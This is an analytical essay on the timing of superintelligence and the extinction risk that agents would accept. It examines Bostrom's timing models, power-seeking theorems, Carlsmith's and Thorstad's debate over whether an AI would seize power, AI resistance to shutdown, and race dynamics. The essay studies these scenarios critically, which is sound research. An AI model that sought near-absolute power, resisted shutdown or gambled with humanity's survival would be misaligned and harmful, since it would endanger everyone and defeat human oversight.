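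If waiting reduces the risk, the effect is usually smaller. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. But some waits become very long. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by only 0.1% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best wait of 612 years. Almost nobody alive today would live to see the launch, so for them this amounts to never launching.

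### A better life as well as a longer one

If life after success is also twice as good as life now, the now-or-never threshold with 3% discounting rises from 44% to 72%. If it is ten times as good, the threshold is 94%. A large improvement in quality of life can therefore offset most of the reduction in acceptable risk that discounting causes.

It also changes how impatience affects timing. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If success brings only longer life, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years, because the extra centuries count for less. If success also makes life twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people don't want to put off a better life that could start immediately.

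### When extra years are worth less

Most people would probably value ten extra years more if they otherwise expected to live 30 years than if they expected to live 1,390. To represent this, Bostrom applies the same kind of utility function that economists use for wealth to the total number of years a person can expect, adjusted for quality and discounted. He takes a curvature of 0.26 from health economics studies, with 0.15 and 0.35 as low and high values.

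At a curvature of 0.26, the value of a life rises with the number of years to the power of 0.74. Without discounting, 1,400 years are then worth about 14 times as much as 40 years (35^0.74), instead of 35 times as much. The highest acceptable risk of death falls from 97.1% to about 93%. At the high value of 0.35, the ratio is about 10 and the highest acceptable risk is 90%.

These curvatures are much lower than the estimates for wealth, and they set no upper limit on the value of a long life. Bostrom also tries a function with an upper limit. As a rough illustration, applying it to undiscounted years gives a ratio of 6.7 and a threshold of 85%, and living forever would barely raise either figure.

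There is good reason to suspect that real people are more cautious. Bostrom himself says that few would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails. A person with a curvature of 0.26 would refuse that toss but would still accept up to a 40% risk of death for the same doubling, which also seems too high.

Suppose someone would accept at most a 10% risk for each doubling. Going from 40 years to 1,400 takes a little over five doublings, so they would accept a total risk of at most 1 − 0.9^5.13, or 42%. This is still very high, but less than half of 97%.

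The next table adds the adjustments one at a time. The last two columns are for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97.1% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| Adding a doubled quality of life | 72% | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
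| Adding a curvature of 0.26 | 61% | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

Bostrom concludes that even substantial aversion to risk doesn't radically change his results. That is reasonable for the launch date, which shifts by only a few years. But the now-or-never figures, which are the ones that matter for an agent with only one chance, are much less stable.

### Why the old, ill and poor have more reason to hurry

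Waiting is most dangerous for people who may soon die. Suppose the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and nobody discounts the future. Under the launch rule, someone who expects to live another five years should want to launch immediately, since they would accept any risk up to 65%. Someone with 40 years left should wait 9.4 years, and someone with 60 years left should wait 12.7 years, until the risk is down to 13%.

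The gap between young and old is probably even wider than in the model, where a person has the same chance of dying every year. Someone expected to live another 60 years therefore has a 1 in 60 chance of dying in the next year, while a healthy 20-year-old's real chance is more like 1 in 1,400. A 20-year-old could wait for decades of safety research without much danger.

Age makes less difference if the choice is now or never. If success would bring a total of 1,400 more years, someone who otherwise has five years left would accept a 99.6% risk of death, and someone with 60 years left would accept 95.7%. But if success would bring a total of only 60 more years, the first person would accept a 92% risk and the second would accept none.

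People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose. If someone's life is half as good as the average now, and success would make everyone's life equally good, they stand to gain twice as much relative to what they have. With a 3% discount rate, this raises their now-or-never threshold from 44% to 72%. Bostrom infers that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

One objection to this conclusion is that about seventy years make a full life and later years add little. The old would then have little to gain, while the young could lose years that matter. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and argues that it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

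The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living even in poor health, but it doesn't show that they would value their thousandth year as much as their eighty-first, which the simple model assumes.

An egoist in sole control would choose the launch date that suited its own age and health. A group of decision-makers might instead wait too long. Bostrom notes that if the people in charge are never very old or very ill, each new generation may prefer to wait a few more decades, and the launch may never happen.

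### A short pause before deployment

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he does not distinguish precisely from superintelligence. Researchers can then test the AGI itself, rather than only weaker systems, and use it to help with their work. Progress will probably slow down once they have made the easiest improvements.

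In one of his scenarios, AGI is available today. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. A risk that starts at 50% falls to 35% in under four months and to 26% after 1.3 years, but takes another five years to reach 20%.

With a 3% discount rate, a doubled quality of life and a curvature of 0.26, the best time to launch is after 1.3 years. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5% and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. The best moment often comes just as progress slows, which is why a pause of a few months or years is best in so many of Bostrom's scenarios.

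He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The first half, reaching AGI quickly, is more controversial. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, AGI would otherwise arrive in five years, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until then. The best plan in the model is to build AGI immediately and launch it 1.3 years later. Most of the model's safety gains come after AGI exists, so building it sooner brings them forward.

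This depends on rates of progress that Bostrom assumed for illustration. It also requires developers who have just raced to build AGI to then pause. If a rival is close behind, they may rush through both stages and lose the benefit of pausing.

Tests help if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In one version of the model, the initial risk could be anything from 1% to 99%, and more dangerous systems are more likely to fail a test. If AGI is available today, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6% and delays the launch by about a year on average. In other scenarios, good results lead to an earlier launch at a slightly higher risk. Tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

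Better medicine would give people another reason to wait. If ordinary medicine reduced death rates to those of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause for an initial risk of 50% would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a 1.5% discount rate. Critics object that Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such advances are, even though the case for hurrying assumes that people will otherwise soon die. He agrees that such advances would be a reason to launch later, but points out that progress against ageing has been slow.

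### What Bostrom does and does not claim

Bostrom says the simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching would increase life expectancy at risks up to 97%. He doesn't present 97% as an acceptable risk, and he says the model leaves out many things that matter. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also sets aside the impersonal view and recommends no policy. It warns that a badly designed pause could push AI development into secret or military projects.

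In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he adds that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the paper's statement about its limited perspective a "deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom disown conclusions that other people will use to justify racing ahead, and that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis before the impersonal one. This criticism is partly unfair, because philosophers often explore a view without endorsing it, and Bostrom states his assumptions early on. But the abstract presents the comparison with surgery as a plain fact about superintelligence, although it is convincing only if one leaves out future generations.

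### Killing 97% to benefit 3%

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of extinction could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch could be certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and to give the other 3% a further 1,400 years each. Everyone's life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years, as it does with a 97% risk of extinction. In a world of eight billion people, this launch would kill 7.76 billion for the benefit of 240 million.

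Most people would find killing 97% of humanity monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer it to a 97% risk of extinction, because the 240 million survivors could rebuild. If the less destructive option is unacceptable, it is hard to see how the extinction gamble could be acceptable. The same objection applies to the more cautious models, where a 20.6% risk at launch corresponds to killing about 1.6 billion people.

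Bostrom replies that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are equally good. He also points out that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives, although they all started with the same chance.

The first reply may support a government that merely declines to ban a technology, but it gives much less support to someone who launches a system believing it will probably kill everyone. The second reply is a real objection to the lottery but a weak reason to prefer extinction, which would achieve equality only by leaving nobody alive.

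Jones acknowledges a similar problem in his own models, where a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people would treat the two differently, which could lower the risks they accept. A pure egoist would be indifferent between them, so the objection doesn't affect predictions of what an egoist would do. It only counts against using expected years of life to decide what society should do.

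### Caring whether the world continues

In the LessWrong discussion, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that a count of healthy years leaves out other things ordinary people want, such as for their children to have happy lives, for the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom answers that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thinks AI could help people understand their world. He says the wish for the world to continue belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction.

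The last answer is the least convincing. If people alive today want humanity to continue, even a person-affecting view can count its survival among their interests. Bostrom's models leave this out because they measure people's interests only by the length and quality of their own lives.

A fairly modest concern for humanity's future could greatly reduce the risk of extinction that people would accept. In the simplest timing model, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. People's life expectancy is longest if the launch comes after 9.4 years, when the risk is 18.6%. If they gave up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of humanity's future, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%, which is two-thirds lower.

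Caring about whether humanity outlives you has less effect on a now-or-never choice. Suppose someone values humanity's survival after their death as much as 400 extra years of their own life. The status quo is then worth 440 years to them and success 1,800, so they would still accept up to a 76% risk of extinction.

Häggström doubts that people think in these terms. He expects that if you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would think you were crazy for asking. He offers no survey, but his caution about inferring people's preferences from a formula is reasonable. He thinks that launching the AI anyway, on the grounds that people are confused about what they really want, would be unacceptably paternalistic.

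He also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent, which he thinks should come from a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom responded to a similar complaint from Kulveit that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. A doctor, for example, can estimate the odds of surviving an operation and still leave the decision to the patient. In this case, however, everyone would face the risk at once, and an egoist in sole control would have no reason of its own to ask for the others' consent.

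## Would near-absolute power attract most agents?

If someone else developed a safe superintelligence and shared the benefits widely, an egoist would become rich and live for centuries without needing to rule the world. Sole control would add command over other people and protection from them, which would let the egoist carry out almost any plan, even if everyone else disliked it.

No existing ruler has this much power. A dictator depends on soldiers and officials, any of whom may desert or turn against him. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn point out in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of the public or of wider elites.

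### Power as a range of options

Tarsney asks whether artificial agents would seek power if we knew nothing about their goals, but his mathematics applies to any expected-utility maximiser, including a human one. He defines an agent's power by the lotteries it can choose between. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Someone who can choose tea, coffee or a coin toss between them has more power than someone who can only choose the coin toss, because the first person has the second person's only option and two others.

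Extra options of this kind never reduce expected utility, since the agent can ignore them, but they may not increase it. The option of tea adds nothing for a person who prefers coffee and could already have it. Power is certain to increase expected utility only if it lets the agent shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, whatever the agent prefers and whatever it was going to do. Money, energy and computing power come close to this because they help with almost any aim.

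Tarsney proves that every expected-utility maximiser would run some risk of a bad outcome to gain near-absolute power, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes. But the risk may be tiny, since the theorem is consistent with an agent that would accept at most a one-in-a-billion chance of death.

Two positions can also differ in power when their options don't overlap. Suppose one visa lets its holder live in any of three countries, and another lets its holder live in either of two others. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random, in a way that favours no outcome over any other. Each of the five countries is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the agent chooses the first visa 60% of the time.

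### When neither position is more powerful

Many comparisons have no such answer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 50%, leaving each of the others at one in six.

An agent that would be happy with any of three outcomes but dreads the fourth should choose the first position, which rules out the fourth, over the second, which leaves a one in six chance of it. An agent that cares about only one outcome should choose the second position, which gives it a 50% chance of that outcome instead of 33%. Tarsney calls the first agent "easy to please" and the other "hard to please", and uses a general version of the example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

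Ordinary ambitions often involve this kind of choice. A secure job protects against poverty, while a political career gives a small chance of high office. We can't say which would give someone more power, in a sense that predicts their choice, without knowing what they want.

Absolute power avoids the difficulty because it includes every other set of options. It lets an agent that is easy to please rule out the outcome it dreads, and an agent that is hard to please get the only outcome it wants. Near-absolute power is almost as good. If it gives the agent its favourite outcome 95% of the time and gets it killed the other 5%, a prize worth 35 times the status quo is instead worth 33.25 times, and the acceptable-risk threshold falls only from 97.1% to 97.0%.

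People can have power in this sense without dominating anyone. Tarsney imagines a group of friends who all want mushrooms and green peppers on their pizza, but who would all give way if anyone asked for something else. Each of them has absolute power over the order. People compete for power only when they want different things and refuse to give way.

### A good life already, or a high price

Tarsney concludes that absolute or near-absolute power would tempt most expected-utility maximisers. The exceptions are agents who already expect a very good life without it and agents for whom seeking it would have very large downsides, such as the loss of a quiet, carefree private life.

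These exceptions differ greatly in how much they reduce the extinction risk an agent would accept. Suppose again that extinction has a utility of 0, the status quo 1 and success 35. If the burdens of ruling the world lower the utility of success by 10, the highest risk the agent would accept falls from 97.1% to 96%. If the agent's ordinary life improves by 10 instead, it falls to 69%. The second drop is larger because the agent gives up its ordinary life whenever it takes the gamble, but bears the burdens of ruling only in the unlikely event that it succeeds.

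The burdens of ruling matter more to an agent with less to gain. If success is worth only twice the status quo, a burden half as large as the value of the status quo lowers the threshold from 50% to 33%, and a burden equal to that value removes any reason to take the gamble.

Power also can't provide everything. Someone who wants to succeed among equals, or to have friends who are free to refuse them, may lose that chance by becoming nearly omnipotent. For such a person, gaining power could be a mistake even if it were safe.

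### How many agents would take the gamble?

Tarsney doesn't calculate how likely an agent with random goals is to seek power at a high risk of failure, although he thinks this would be the most interesting figure. To make such calculations possible, he suggests the simple assumption that each outcome's utility is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are so many possible outcomes that the best has a utility of almost 1. The status quo has a random utility u, and extinction has a random utility e. If p is the probability of extinction, the agent takes the gamble when

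(1 − p) + p × e > u.

On average, this is true for a fraction 1 − p/2 of agents. At a 97% risk of extinction, 51.5% of them would accept.

That figure is misleading because half of these agents prefer extinction to the status quo, since the random draw doesn't build in any preference for staying alive. Among the agents that prefer the status quo to extinction, the fraction that would accept a risk p of extinction is 1 − p. Half would accept a 50% risk, one in ten would accept 90%, and 3% would accept 97%. All of them would take near-absolute power if it carried no risk of extinction, but very few would take it at the odds in the extinction argument.

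The answer depends heavily on the assumed distribution of utilities. If the typical agent valued ordinary life at 1% of the best possible outcome, at least half would accept the 97% risk. If it valued ordinary life at 90%, at least half would refuse even an 11% risk. Nearly every agent could therefore want near-absolute power, even if most would not risk their lives for it.

### Modest wants and unlimited ones

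Bostrom and colleagues think that extra power quickly loses value for typical people. They suggest that most people would much prefer guaranteed power over their own life to a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of no power at all.

This is plausible, but it only shows that these people value power over ten lives less than ten times as much as power over one. Someone who valued power over ten lives nine times as much would refuse the offer but still accept up to an 89% chance of ending up with no power. To rule out people accepting high risks, we would have to know how strongly they prefer the safe option.

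Someone who wants good health, a few friends and a garden has less to gain from near-omnipotence than someone who wants to control as many stars as possible. If near-omnipotence would make the first person's life 25% better, they would refuse any extinction risk above 20%. At a 97% risk, the gamble is worth less than 4% of the life they have now. If success would be worth a million times the status quo to the second person, the gamble is still worth 30,000 times the status quo at a 97% risk, and 100 times at 99.99%.

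### Sole control or a share?

These people would also react very differently to an offer of a share in a rich world. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that a technologically mature civilisation could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars. Divided equally among eight billion people, that is at least 125 million stars each, though the gardener has no use for even one. On a smaller scale, a world economy 50 to 75 times its 2017 size could pay everyone $40,000 a year with 5% of its output.

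The next table shows how much an equal share reduces the temptation to seize everything. It uses economists' formula for the utility of consumption and Jones's estimate that a year of ordinary American life is worth six years of consumption. In the last column, a safe share would make the agent 1,000 times as rich as the average American, and sole control would give it all eight billion shares.

| Curvature (γ) | Highest acceptable risk if the alternative is ordinary life | Highest acceptable risk if the alternative is an equal share |
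|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.3% | 0.014% |
| 1 | 83% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 99.9999% | 99.999% |
| 0 | Over 99.99999% | Over 99.99999% |

At a γ of 2, sole control is worth barely more than an equal share, because the share already brings the agent close to its maximum utility. At a γ of 1, adding everyone else's share to its own would nearly triple the agent's utility, so it would still accept a 64% risk. At a γ of 0, where every extra dollar is worth as much as the last, an equal share is worth very little compared with sole control.

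Even that last agent would accept a large enough share. If its utility is proportional to the resources it controls, and its project has a 3% chance of success, it would do better with a guaranteed 4% of everything. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues that agents with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. For example, if two equally strong rivals each have a 40% chance of winning a war and there is a 20% chance that the war destroys everything, an even split is better for both. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) applies similar reasoning to AI systems that might fight humanity. Lowering an AI's chance of victory also gives it less reason to attack.

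A share is only valuable to an agent that trusts other people to let it keep that share. Suppose the agent with a γ of 2 sees a 10% chance that a rival will kill it before it can enjoy its share. It would then accept up to a 10% risk of extinction for sole control, if sole control would make it safe. An agent that needs little more wealth will therefore accept roughly as much risk from its own project as it already faces from its rivals. For an agent with modest wants, protection from rivals is probably the most valuable thing that near-absolute power can offer.

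Other people want things that nobody can share. Someone who wants to command everyone, or to have the whole world live by one religion, would get little from an eight-billionth of the stars, however much wealth that share held. If they care about that aim far more than about anything in their present life, they might accept a very high risk to achieve it.

### From useful to worth any price

Even if power would help agents with many different goals, they may not pursue it, and those that do may stop well short of taking it from everyone else. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a common case for catastrophic risk from AI needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

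Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing.

The first part of this objection doesn't apply to a pure egoist, who by definition cares about none of those things for their own sake, but it is a good reason to doubt that many pure egoists exist. The second part is harder to dismiss, because even a selfish person may not want to rule. Tarsney's definition of absolute power includes the ability to live quietly and leave everyone alone, so someone who dislikes ruling could still find it useful. But a person who would use it only to live quietly has little reason to risk their life to get it.

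Thorstad asks how far an artificial agent's goals would have to differ from what people want for it to be dangerous in the way the argument requires. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals but would hardly be a threat. A dangerous one would have to care far too little about humanity losing control or, like the star collector, care so much about something else that an achievable amount of it outweighed that loss.

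Thorstad doubts that developers will produce such extreme agents, partly because language models show considerable moral understanding. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, since a system can answer a moral question correctly and still act differently when pursuing a goal.

### Counting goals

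Thorstad also criticises a 2021 theorem by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, which implies that most possible reward functions favour keeping options open over shutting down. He imagines adding Dreamland, a place that agents can never leave, with a huge number of harmless states such as counting sheep. By the theorem's method of counting, most agents would go there and stay. If this is correct, adding Dreamland would be an easy way to make them harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, counting states is also weak evidence about whether agents would resist being shut down.

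This objection doesn't undermine the claim that absolute power has the highest possible expected utility, because that claim is true of every utility function and doesn't depend on counting them. An agent with absolute power could always choose to enter Dreamland. The objection does apply to the calculation that 3% of random agents would accept a 97% risk, because we have no reason to think that real agents get their goals at random. Tarsney accepts he hasn't shown that they do. He replies that exact probabilities matter less for the first superintelligent agent, because even a 50% chance that it would seek power would be alarming.

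In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) considers a model in which an agent strips the region where humans live of its resources if it can gain more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there. He suggests several ways to prevent such trade-offs, including moral constraints, bounded utility and risk aversion. The last two may not be enough in the extinction gamble, because agents with bounded utility or moderate risk aversion can still accept very high risks. A firm moral constraint against killing people would stop them, but a pure egoist has no such constraint.

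The philosopher Joe Carlsmith partly defends the argument that Thorstad criticises. He says that an AI's decision to seize power depends on its chance of success, how much it wants the power, how much it fears failure, what it is unwilling to do along the way, and how satisfied it would be with its best alternative. If it could take over very easily and in many different ways, most of these factors would hardly matter. It would only have to value taking over slightly more than the alternative. Carlsmith thinks it is much harder to show that an AI without such an overwhelming advantage would try to take over.

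Unlike an easy takeover, the extinction gamble will probably kill the agent, so a slight preference for power is not nearly enough to make the agent accept it.

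## Do selfish agents accept more risk than altruistic ones?

A selfish agent accepts more risk than an altruistic one if it would keep most of the benefits, or if it would probably die before the project became safer. In other cases the two may accept the same risk. Some altruists would accept far more risk than a selfish agent, because they hope for a future much larger than anything one person could enjoy.

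### The deaths an egoist leaves out

At the value of life that US agencies use, a 1% risk of death costs an egoist $100,000. At the same value, a 1% risk of extinction costs the other eight billion people $800 trillion, which is several times what the world produces in a year. Economists call the $800 trillion an external cost because it falls on people other than the decision-maker.

This total leaves out future generations, whom an egoist also ignores. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from other causes, it would last another 1,000 years on average. With a steady population of eight billion and 80-year lifespans, about 100 billion more people would be born in that time, or more than twelve for every person alive today.

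Extinction differs from ordinary pollution, however, because the person who causes it also dies. A factory owner keeps the profit from emitting a ton of carbon dioxide and bears perhaps an eight-billionth of the damage. With extinction, the harm to others leads an egoist and an altruist to accept different risks only if the gains are shared unequally or the altruist also counts future people.

In an online discussion of AI risk, one participant guessed the highest probability of extinction that different people would accept when activating a powerful AI, assuming that a long wait could make it very safe.

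| Person | Guess at the highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Cares strongly about the far future | 1 in 10 billion |
| Cares somewhat about the far future | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average person | 1% |
| Cares only about people alive today | 10% |
| Selfish researcher | 30% |
| Older selfish researcher who loves fame or power | 90% |

These numbers don't come from a survey. Their author was surprised that the selfish researcher differed so little from the altruist who cares only about living people, and concluded that most of the variation comes from how much people care about future generations.

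### Who can afford to wait

Suppose a 55-year-old can launch an AI now, with a 50% risk of human extinction, or leave it for seventy years, when the risk will be 1% but they will almost certainly be dead. An egoist would be choosing between a 50% chance of an extremely long life and perhaps thirty more ordinary years. But waiting nearly doubles humanity's chance of a good outcome, unless something else destroys humanity first.

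In a simple model of this comparison, the technology either kills everyone or permanently removes every other threat to the agent's survival. The agent cares only about reaching that safe state, so life before the launch has no value to it. The current risk from launching is r, which falls at a rate of 10% a year, and the background hazard h is the yearly chance of losing everything while waiting.

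Over a short delay, the chance of a successful launch, 1 − r, grows at a yearly rate of 0.10 × r/(1 − r). The chance of surviving to make the launch shrinks at the rate h. The agent should wait while the first rate is larger and launch when the two are equal:

r/(1 − r) = h/0.10, which is the same as r = h/(h + 0.10).

An individual with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying launches at a risk of 0.025/0.125, or 20%. A planner who cares about humanity's survival and sees a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction launches at 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. Bostrom's model gives 19.2% instead of 20% for an individual who would live forever after success, only because 10% is the total fall over each year in his model but a continuous rate in the formula here.

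As in Growiec and Prettner's model, the hazard a selfish person counts includes their own mortality as well as the risk of extinction, while a planner for a steady population counts only extinction in the long run.

The next table applies the formula to a risk that starts at 50%. The last column shows humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, if the true background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year.

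| Who decides | Yearly hazard they face | Risk at launch | Wait | Humanity's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner for humanity | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years | 95% |
| Government that fears nuclear attack | 1% | 9% | 17 years | 89% |
| Person with 40 years left | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years | 79% |
| Person with 5 years left | 20% | 50% | None | 50% |

The person's interests conflict with the planner's. The person with 40 years left has a 64% chance of reaching the safe state if they choose the date, but only a 37% chance if they wait for the planner's date.

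The gap between the planner and the individual narrows when the background risk of extinction is higher. If that risk rises from 0.1% to 1% a year, the highest risk the planner will accept from a launch rises from 1% to 9%, while the individual's limit rises only from 20% to about 25%. Growiec and Prettner describe a related paradox, in which people who recognise a higher risk of extinction become more impatient and have less reason to invest in preventing it, except through measures they believe will reduce the risk.

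Under this model, the most cautious of the guesses above also looks doubtful. Starting from 50%, the risk would take about 223 years to fall to 1 in 10 billion. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 20% chance of going extinct while it waited. Someone who cared only about the far future should launch much sooner, unless they thought other dangers were almost negligible.

The formula's weakest assumption is that life before the launch has no value. If the technology could never become safer, under the formula even the planner should accept any risk short of certainty, because a constant background hazard eventually kills everyone. Humanity would give up an expected 1,000 years for one chance in a million of permanent safety. That could make sense only if the years after success were worth vastly more than the years before it.

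Good safety research can also increase the risk of extinction when a selfish developer controls the technology. Suppose launching now carries a 30% risk, and the developer will launch once it falls to 20%. That would take about four years, but in three years a careful government will take over and wait until the risk falls to 1%. Humanity's total risk is then about 4%, mostly from dangers during the long wait. If someone publishes a technique that halves the launch risk to 15%, the developer launches immediately, exposing humanity to a 15% risk instead of 4%. The technique would have reduced the risk if the developer had been going to keep control anyway.

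### Ordinary people and small contributions

People with normal feelings for others can also ignore most of the harm to others when they make a choice. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes a client who can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. The client believes that using such systems is gradually taking power away from humanity and dislikes this, but one more customer makes little difference and the saving is large.

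Another example is someone deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model so far. They think there is a 1% chance that this model is the one that threatens humanity. If they value humanity's future ten times as much as their career, the expected loss from deploying it equals a tenth of their career. They will deploy it if cancelling would damage their career by more than that.

The incentive to stop is even weaker if a competitor would probably deploy an equally dangerous model anyway. If this person thinks there is a 90% chance of that, cancelling prevents only a tenth of the expected loss, which is worth 1% of their career. If every developer reasons this way, they may all deploy systems that none of them would have deployed alone.

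These examples are hypothetical, but the attitudes behind them are common. AI Impacts points out that people usually give strangers in the future much less weight than themselves today, and that many say they don't care about humanity's long-run survival for its own sake. If the harm is decades away, they may also enjoy the benefits for the rest of their lives and suffer almost none of the harm.

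### When a rival would launch anyway

In a race, even an agent that cares about everyone may have no reason to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players competing to launch an advanced AI. The winner takes a prize worth V. Launching costs I, and the AI is safe with probability π. If it isn't, each player loses D, whoever launched it.

A player who launches first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I. If the rival launches instead, the player gets no prize and expects −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases, so launching first is better whenever πV is greater than I.

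Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, launching reduces the launcher's payoff by 1, and a catastrophe reduces each player's payoff by 100. Launching first is better than losing the race if the prize is worth more than 2, but it is better than nobody launching only if the prize is worth more than 102. If the prize is between 2 and 102, both players would prefer that nobody launched, yet each launches to beat the other. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens it by making a launch less worthwhile without weakening the incentive to be first.

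Altruism doesn't solve the problem. Players who count every death on Earth have a much larger D, but it still cancels out. Altruism can even strengthen the incentive to launch if players believe they are more careful than their rivals. Suppose a player thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and the rival's has a 50% chance. With D at 100, launching first reduces the expected loss by 10, which is more than the cost of launching even if the prize is worthless. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so if both players think they are the safer one, the more altruistic player may be more eager to launch.

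The cancellation depends on the rival being certain to launch. If there is a 20% chance that the rival would hold back, waiting avoids a fifth of the expected catastrophe, and the prize must be worth more than 22, instead of 2, to justify launching. Tan also discusses work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon on the stage before a race begins. They find that both sides can have a stable reason to cooperate if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of being first.

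### The unilateralist's curse

The risk also rises with the number of people who can act alone, even if they all want what is best for everyone. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. It took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm, the landowner Thomas Austin, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

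In their model, several people independently estimate the value of an action, and each goes ahead if their own estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1, and the estimates have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of mistakenly going ahead. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people, 58% with five and 97% with twenty. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish and the estimates are correct on average, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

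Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who can each act alone should become less willing to do so. They could share their evidence first, or each could estimate the action's value assuming that everyone else has judged it harmful. In one version of the model with four people, each should act only if their estimate is above 1, rather than above zero. The rule applies in reverse when one person can block something useful. Giving everybody a veto over a dangerous technology would therefore create another version of the curse, in which one person's mistake could block a use that is worthwhile.

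*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle. This is a fair objection to applying the principle everywhere, since a society in which nobody acted without general agreement would lose many useful discoveries. The objection is weaker for extinction, because past successes are poor evidence about an action that could leave no one to correct a mistake.

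Selfish agents differ in what they want as well as in what they believe, so a group of them can be very dangerous even if almost all its members are cautious. In the earlier calculation with random goals, 3% of agents that preferred ordinary life to extinction would accept a 97% risk for near-absolute power. Among 23 agents with that preference, there is an even chance that at least one would accept. The 3% comes from an arbitrary assumption about goals, and real people with similar information and upbringings are less independent than the calculation assumes.

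### Altruists who would accept extinction

In a 2022 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, the economist Tyler Cowen offered Bankman-Fried a double-or-nothing game with the Earth, with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried, who agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian, first asked whether the second Earth would be in a separate universe, since humanity might otherwise have settled it anyway. He said he would play repeatedly because it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

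Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.22, but there is a 99.9% chance that none are left. A pure egoist would refuse even the first round, because it would gain nothing from a second Earth. Cowen (2024) reports in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* that a judge brought up Bankman-Fried's willingness to gamble with life on Earth when discussing his misuse of customers' money. An answer to a thought experiment is weak evidence of what someone would do, but it shows that a person can accept the reasoning without being selfish.

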